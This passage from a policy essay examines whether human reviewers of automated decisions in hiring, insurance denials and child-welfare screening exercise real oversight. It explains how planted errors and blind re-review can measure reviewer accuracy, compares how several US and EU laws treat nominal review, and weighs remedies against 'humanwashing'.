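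The fault accidentally gave screeners wrong scores, as researchers do on purpose in experiments. It was an imperfect test because it didn't affect cases at random and many of the errors may have been easy to notice. The screeners also had advantages that Cigna's doctors apparently lacked. They had heard the caller's allegation, which the score didn't take into account, and could look up the family's records themselves.

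In a 2022 study of four years of decisions, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues estimated that the program alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated. With the screeners' decisions, the gap was 9 points. The county correctly objected that it had never let the program decide alone, but the comparison is needed to see what the screeners contributed. The smaller gap doesn't show that their decisions were more accurate.

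### Planted errors and blind re-review

An organisation can measure *d* directly, without waiting for a fault, by planting wrong outputs among the real ones and counting how many its reviewers catch. With 50 planted errors, the poor reviewer in the table would catch about five and the good one about 45, a difference that luck can't plausibly explain. Planting outputs known to be right would measure *f* in the same way, although measuring a rate as low as 0.2 percent would take thousands of them.

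Once *d* and *f* are known, the override rate becomes informative, because the formula can be solved for the software's own error rate:

*e* = (override rate − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

For the poor reviewer this gives (0.69 − 0.2) / (10 − 0.2), or 5 percent, and for the good one 0.5 percent. The organisation would learn that its software was ten times worse than it might have assumed from the override rate.

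Planted errors must resemble the software's real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot only the planted ones. The organisation must also intercept them before they affect anyone. Planting makes errors more common, and people find common errors more easily than rare ones, so the test may overstate how many real errors a reviewer catches. An organisation that keeps planting errors indefinitely avoids most of this last problem, because its reviewers always work under test conditions.

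Planting errors also requires cases with a clear right answer. A bank can plant a refusal that wrongly cites a missed payment. A wrong "predicted reliability" score is harder to plant because nobody knows the right score.

Blind re-review suits such cases better. A second qualified person decides a random sample of cases from the original evidence, without seeing the software's output or the first decision. If the second reviewers were always right, they would find about 47 wrong decisions in a sample of 1,000 in the left column of the table and two or three in the right. But reviewers disagree with one another, and if two careful people would reach different results in 10 percent of files, that would hide most of the difference between the columns. Having two people re-review each file separately would show how much disagreement is normal, and a panel could then settle the disputed cases.

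Re-review is slow. At 15 minutes per file, reading 1,000 files once takes 250 hours, more than twice as long as Cigna's doctors apparently spent on 300,000 denials. But only a sample of files needs re-review, and the sample includes the files of people who never appealed.

Green proposes that before using an algorithm, government agencies should have to justify its use in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and win public approval. An agency could gather some of that evidence during a pilot by planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them. The pilot couldn't show that reviewers would stay as careful after a year of mostly correct outputs, so the agency would need to repeat the test.

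### What review times add

Review times are easier to collect than the results of either test, and they are most useful for ruling out individual review. A doctor can't read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so a time that short shows that the doctor didn't read it, whatever the override rate is.

How review time varies between cases is more informative than the average. A reviewer who reads the files should usually take longer over a long one, or over one that contradicts the software's output. Someone who spends nine seconds on every case, including cases with planted errors, probably isn't reading much. Time stamps can also show that cases were approved in batches, which an average hides.

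## One hiring tool under each law, and the incentive to add a nominal reviewer

Suppose an employer buys software trained on past hiring data to score job applications. It scores 1,000 applications and flags the lowest 700 for rejection. The employer could let the software send the rejections, or have a recruiter approve them at six seconds each, which takes 70 minutes. Or a recruiter could read all 1,000 applications alongside their scores and change any result without asking a manager. At ten minutes per application, that takes about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work.

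The table shows whether each law would cover the rejections, assuming the law otherwise applies to the employer, the job and the applicants. "Yes" means that the law's duties or restrictions apply, not that the employer has broken them.

| Law | Nobody reviews | Six-second approval | Full reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 22 of the GDPR | Yes | Yes, on the data protection authorities' reading | Probably not, unless the recruiter relies heavily on the score |
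| EU: AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UK: Article 22A | Yes | Almost certainly | Probably not |
| New York City: Local Law 144 | Yes | Yes, if the recruiter considers only the score | Doubtful: it depends on the score's weight |
| California: ADMT rules, from January 2027 | Yes | Almost certainly | No, if the recruiter knows how to interpret the score |
| Colorado: SB 26-189, from January 2027 | Yes | Yes | Probably |

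A recruiter who approves the tool's recommendations in six seconds doesn't take the employer outside any of these laws. Only a literal reading of "solely" in the GDPR would do that, and the EU's data protection authorities have rejected that reading. The employer therefore benefits from such quick approval only if nobody finds out how the recruiter works.

The laws treat a careful recruiter differently. In the UK and California, whether the law applies depends mainly on the quality of the review. In New York and Colorado, it depends on how much the score influenced the result, which has also mattered in the EU since SCHUFA. The AI Act classifies the tool as high-risk because of its purpose, so neither factor matters there. Suppose the recruiter reads everything and upholds 690 of the 700 rejections. California's rules don't apply, because the recruiter analysed each case, but Colorado's act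 probably does, because the recruiter saw a score before each decision and the employer would have to show that the score hardly affected the decisions.

Two recruiters who do the same job for the same length of time can also differ in when they look at the score, which none of this captures well. One forms a view of each application before seeing the score, while the other reads the application with the score already in mind. Baum and Laux treat this order as a separate question from the person's place in the process, and point out that a human's value as an independent check often depends on it. California's test treats both recruiters the same if they both analyse the output, but in Colorado the first recruiter's notes could help rebut the presumption of influence.

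Many employers probably use a fourth arrangement, in which the software discards the 700 and a recruiter reads only the remaining 300, so no person reviews the rejected applicants. K.C. Halm, a lawyer interviewed by Fleischer-Black for *NYC AI Audit Law* in September 2023, said that a tool that leaves only 30 CVs for people to read arguably brings the employer back within New York's law, because the employer relied solely on the software to exclude everyone else. Another lawyer, Jey Kumarasamy, said that recruiters often don't read the lowest-ranked applications, although employers say they don't blindly trust scores. Both can be true of the same employer, because its recruiters may disagree with the software's ranking of the top 300 and never see the rest.

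### Who decides first

Under every law in the table except the AI Act, which leaves the decision to the provider, the employer is the first to judge whether its own process is covered. *Null Compliance* notes that regulators commonly leave this judgement to the companies they regulate, so New York isn't unusual. But it found that Local Law 144 has no formal procedure for challenging an employer's conclusion that the law doesn't apply to it.

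A rejected applicant may get the same email under all three arrangements, with no mention of software. Outsiders can check slightly more under the AI Act because they can see how a product is advertised, while the other laws depend on facts about the employer's office that only the employer can observe.

Colorado's rules and the Amsterdam appeal court put the burden of proof on the employer, which partly offsets this, but only once someone has started an investigation or a lawsuit.

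### Why a nominal reviewer can pay

The argument that these laws encourage nominal review has three premises: complying is expensive, nominal review is cheap, and regulators rarely find out whether a review is genuine. If all three hold, an employer that cares only about cost will have someone click "approve" so that it can claim people make its decisions.

Michael Veale and Lilian Edwards raised the problem in 2018, and Wagner in 2019. Green built on their work, arguing that rules like Article 22 "may create an incentive to introduce superficial human oversight" because, as written, they don't apply if a human is even nominally involved. The loophole was obvious enough that some regulators stopped calling for such restrictions, and Green cites Canada's privacy commissioner as an example.

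Wilson and colleagues describe a related practice, which they call "humanwashing" by analogy with greenwashing. Companies and commentators say a system has a "human in the loop" to make it sound safe, without explaining what the human does. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the description is probably humanwashing if the human has no evident effect on a decision. The lack of an evident effect is a good reason to ask questions, but it would be a poor legal test, because a diligent reviewer of very accurate software also has little visible effect, as the override-rate formula shows.

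Some invented but plausible numbers show how strong the incentive could be. Suppose an employer makes 20,000 decisions a year, pays reviewers $40 an hour, and would spend $60,000 a year on complying with the law. Nominal review, at ten seconds per case, takes 56 hours and costs about $2,200. Genuine review, at ten minutes per case, takes 3,333 hours and costs about $133,000. Nominal review is about $57,800 cheaper than complying, so it remains the cheapest choice unless the expected penalty (the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size) is larger than that. Genuine review costs the most and gives up much of the labour the software was supposed to save.

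The result depends a lot on volume. The last column of this table is the difference between nominal review and the cheaper of the two honest options.

| Decisions a year | Ten-second review | Ten-minute review | Compliance | Expected penalty needed to deter nominal review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $222 | $13,333 | $60,000 | $13,111 |
| 9,000 | $1,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $59,000 |
| 20,000 | $2,222 | $133,333 | $60,000 | $57,778 |
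| 200,000 | $22,222 | $1,333,333 | $60,000 | $37,778 |

Below 9,000 decisions a year, genuine review costs less than complying, so a small employer might reasonably avoid the law by having people do the work. Above that, an honest employer would automate openly and comply. (In practice compliance costs would also rise with volume, since more rejected applicants means more requests to answer.)

At 20,000 decisions, genuine review costs less than compliance if each case takes less than four and a half minutes. That may be long enough to check whether an applicant has a driving licence, but probably not to judge a career history. The temptation to fake a review is therefore greatest for cases that take a long time to judge, which are presumably also the cases where careful review would help most.

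### How good are the premises?

The $60,000 could be far too high. The figures behind California's savings estimate come to about $86,000 per covered business over ten years, or less than $9,000 a year. At that price, nominal review would save our employer only about $6,400 a year, and a modest chance of a fine would outweigh that saving.

It could also be too low, because complying can expose an employer to lawsuits. *Null Compliance* points out that no federal body has promised to protect employers from liability over audits they publish under a local law. An employer that never commissions an audit can also say that it didn't know of any bias. The paper calls this deliberate ignorance and says it is a familiar response to monitoring laws in other fields. The cost is even higher when the law prohibits automation outright. If none of Article 22's exceptions applies, the employer can lawfully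 keep the software only if a person genuinely reviews its decisions. The expected penalty must then exceed about $131,000 to deter nominal review.

How strongly the penalty deters an employer depends on the chance of getting caught. New York's theoretical maximum for one tool is $547,500 a year, so the expected penalty reaches $57,800 only if the employer has at least a 10.6 percent chance of paying the maximum. That maximum is uncertain because, according to *Null Compliance*, the law doesn't specify whether a violation is per system, per applicant or per job posting. An employer that publishes nothing has had a very low chance of getting caught, because the city has mostly waited for complaints.

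European regulators can impose far larger fines. If an employer expected a $10 million fine, about a 0.6 percent chance of being caught would be enough to deter it. Few employers expect the largest fines, but the Dutch penalty against Uber has made them easier to imagine.

The calculation also leaves out most of the reasons companies obey laws. Managers may want to do the right thing, their lawyers may refuse to endorse a false description, and a recruiter who resents clicking through 700 rejections may tell a journalist. It identifies the cheapest choice for a company indifferent to these reasons, but doesn't estimate how many such companies there are.

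### Predicted and documented evasion

The best evidence that companies have behaved as Green, Wagner, and Veale and Edwards predicted comes from New York, shortly after enforcement of Local Law 144 began. Paul White, who audits workforce practices, told Fleischer-Black that several clients had put their audits aside after the final rules of April 2023 changed the definition. White said the clients explained that "they had enough substantial human involvement". James Sherer, a lawyer at another firm, had heard from organisations that considered their tools "not sufficiently determinative" to need an audit.

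These accounts are second-hand, and neither adviser named the clients or said exactly how many there were. They show that companies used human involvement as a reason to abandon planned audits, but not that the involvement was nominal. An employer whose recruiters really give the score less weight than other factors is outside New York's law, and Kumarasamy thought many companies were "reasonably" taking this position.

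These advisers also didn't describe anyone hiring a reviewer for this purpose. Most employers wouldn't have needed to, since they already had recruiters. *Null Compliance* found no vendor in 2024 that appeared to offer fully automated hiring, so nearly every tool the law could cover already involved a person. The incentive may therefore lead employers to overstate their existing recruiters' role more than to add reviewers.

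Companies had other ways to avoid publishing an audit. Some discussed no longer using the tools for jobs in New York City, although Kumarasamy didn't know whether they went ahead. Others may have read "publish" as requiring them to show the audit only to candidates. A missing audit is therefore weak evidence that a company used a nominal reviewer. Commenters told the California Privacy Protection Agency that businesses had used minimal human involvement to circumvent New York's law, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

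Nominal review is better documented, notably in Cigna's records. But Cigna's case concerns duties to have a doctor decide, not a law that stops applying when one does. If a law required human review instead of exempting decisions that receive it, employers would therefore have a similar reason to fake the review, since faking it would still be cheaper than doing it properly.

Nobody seems to have published evidence of a company both adding a reviewer to escape a law and knowing that the reviewer changes nothing. Proving this would probably take internal emails or a witness, so the lack of a published case is only slight evidence that it doesn't happen.

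### When the reviewer takes the blame

A nominal reviewer can also be blamed for the system's mistakes. Green argues that human oversight policies shift responsibility from the leaders who chose a system to the relatively powerless employees who operate it. A vendor or agency can credit the algorithm for successes and blame the operator for failures.

Green's main example is the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a facial recognition system misidentified him. All three companies that produced the system blamed its users. The city's police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet according to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The investigators made a serious mistake, since they could have checked the match, but they hadn't chosen to buy a tool that was nearly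 always wrong.

In a milder example, Austria's employment service praised its jobseeker algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it described the output as only a "second opinion" for staff to review. It is hard to see how staff can be a safeguard against the algorithm's mistakes if they are supposed to follow it because its judgment is better than theirs.

The recruiter who spends six seconds on each decision would be in a similar position. The employer set the pace, chose the software and decided what the screen shows, but the recruiter's name is on 700 rejections. If the software marked down everyone over 50, the employer can say that a trained professional approved each decision. This wouldn't normally get the employer out of a discrimination claim, because employers are usually liable for what their staff do at work. But the recruiter could lose their job over it,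 and it shifts attention from the software to the recruiter.

Legislators can limit this. In discrimination cases, Colorado's act divides liability between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault, and it voids contracts in which one agrees to cover liability for the other's discrimination. The act doesn't add the reviewer as a third party at fault, but it can't stop an employer from disciplining the recruiter. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls review without real capacity for independent judgement "fictional human oversight", and lists organisational protection among the things a reviewer needs, along with expertise, time, evidence and authority. None of the laws in the table explicitly requires that protection, although the Dutch data protection authority's draft guidance touches on it.

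### Replies to the incentive argument

Defenders of these laws can reply that a test of the review's quality already deals with nominal review, as the California Privacy Protection Agency did when critics raised self-certification. This answers Green's point about the letter of the law but not the argument about cost, because the test exposes employers to a penalty for nominal review without making anyone more likely to notice it.

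Even so, the test probably has some effect. If "solely" were read literally, a cautious lawyer could tell a client that six-second approval was lawful, but now the lawyer would have to advise against it. That should stop companies that want to avoid the law without breaking it, and there are probably more of those than companies willing to lie.

Another defence is that unreviewed uses carry more risk, so regulators with few staff should start there. Unreviewed uses are plausibly riskier than genuinely reviewed ones, as Michigan's record of fraud accusations suggests. But the relevant comparison here is between no review and nominal review, and there is little reason to think that six seconds of attention removes much risk. It might catch a blank file or a duplicate, but it might also do harm if managers stop testing the software because they think the recruiter is checking it, which is the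 "false sense of security" that Green warns about.

The practical objection to broader laws is that they would burden businesses for using trivial software. Businesses asked the California Privacy Protection Agency to exempt "search term software", such as a recruiter's keyword search of CVs. The agency refused, partly because it wasn't clear what the term would include. It added that a business using such a search to make a significant decision without human involvement should have to comply. This seems right, because if nobody reviews the CVs that a search for "Python" leaves out, the search rejects those applicants just as a scoring tool would.

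A legislature can address businesses' valid concern about broader definitions by excluding trivial software, without making the exclusion depend on human involvement. The Colorado General Assembly exempted 14 technologies by name, including spell-checkers, firewalls and calculators, and separately excluded low-stakes decisions such as routine scheduling. Lists like this go out of date, and some entries cause problems, as with the spreadsheets, but an employer can't get its scoring tool onto the list by hiring a reviewer.

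### Triggers that depend on influence or on the type of decision

If a law's coverage depends on how much a score influences the decision, adding a person helps an employer only if that person reduces the score's influence. This removes the simplest form of the incentive to add a nominal reviewer, but it gives employers a reason to understate the influence, as New York's experience with weights shows. Colorado's presumption is the best answer so far because it puts the risk of uncertainty on the employer, although influence remains just as hard to measure.

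If the law instead applied according to the type of decision, human review would not affect whether a tool was covered. The law would cover any software that scores job applicants, as the AI Act largely does and as *Null Compliance* recommends for New York. All three arrangements in our example would be covered, so an employer would save nothing by spending $2,200 on a nominal reviewer.

This is the most effective way to remove the incentive, but it imposes the same duties on an employer whose recruiters read every application and ignore the scores as on one that automates everything. Employers therefore have one less reason to review carefully. A legislature could write that reason back into the law, for instance by requiring less of employers that prove their review works. But this would bring back part of the problem, since employers would again gain from exaggerating what their reviewers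 do.

A trigger based on the type of decision also works better if the law can reach the companies that build the software. *Null Compliance* notes that New York City can regulate employers within its jurisdiction but not developers and platforms based elsewhere. Employers there have to arrange audits of systems whose training data neither they nor their auditors can usually inspect. The EU can put the duty on providers because its market is large enough.

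### Requiring evidence of the review

A legislature could keep human involvement as the trigger but require employers to prove it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists measures that include requiring a documented reason for agreeing with the software as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of the cases where the reviewer agreed for rubber-stamping. Polish counsellors had to justify only the profiles they changed, which made agreeing easier. If recruiters also had to give a reason for agreeing, it would at least no longer be a shortcut.

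If each reason takes a minute to write, giving reasons for 20,000 decisions adds about $13,300, raising the cost of a fake review from $2,200 to around $15,600. That narrows the gap between fake review and compliance by nearly a quarter, which isn't much. The added cost could also disappear if the recruiter pastes the same sentence into every file or has a language model write the reasons. The sample audit is better value. Having a second person re-read 400 files, or 2 percent, at ten minutes each costs about $2,700, only slightly more than the nominal review. Identical reasons would also be easy to notice in a sample of that size.

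*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* goes further and recommends replacing claims about a human in the loop with explicit tests of whether reviewers can exercise independent judgement. An employer would have to show, for example, that the recruiter could see the whole application, had enough time to read it, and could delay a rejection. These facts are easier to check than whether the recruiter was thinking. The tests would detect the six-second recruiter, but not one who has ten minutes per file and spends most of that time on something else.

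However, employers should not have to meet a quota of overrides. Green observes that some official guidance comes close to requiring one, by warning that decisions count as solely automated if people agree with the software too often. Suppose 99 percent of our 700 rejections are correct, and a regulator expects recruiters to change at least 5 percent. Recruiters would have to reverse at least 35 rejections. At most seven of those would be wrong, so at least 28 of the reversals would be mistakes. Green argues that software that needs many overrides should be improved or abandoned, which makes more sense than requiring recruiters to override a fixed share of its decisions.

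### Approval before use

Green wants governments to stop treating the reviewer as the main safeguard and to decide beforehand whether an algorithm belongs in the process. Some uses would be prohibited regardless of who reviews them. For the rest, an agency would consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, software could make most of the decisions, and too much human involvement might make them worse. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. They should also do so in mixed cases, unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

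Suppose a city wants our hiring tool for its own departments. Judging who would make a good social worker takes discretion, so the city would have to show that recruiters choose better with the scores than without them. Green suggests testing this in a laboratory, first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with practitioners. Once the tool was in use, the city would keep monitoring it, for instance by checking whether recruiters' overrides differ by race.

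The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it. State and federal agencies could adapt the procedure they already use for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal and respond to comments.

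The six-second recruiter would not help the city under this system. The tool would need approval with or without a reviewer, and Green would assume that the review was ineffective until the city proved otherwise. The proposal also addresses the worry about blame, because the officials who justified the tool would have signed the report.

But council members can approve a report without reading it, just as a recruiter can approve a rejection without reviewing it. The risk is smaller because there are far fewer reports than rejections and anyone can read them. Still, Green accepts that getting the public to participate properly is an unsolved problem. Approval is also slow, and it suits public bodies better than private employers, which have no council to ask.

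A legislature could still apply part of the idea to private employers. An employer could claim an exemption based on its recruiters' review only after filing evidence that they catch the software's mistakes, such as the results of a test with planted errors. Until then, the law would apply. Honest employers would pay for a test they may not need, but a regulator could find the others by checking which employers use the software and haven't filed.
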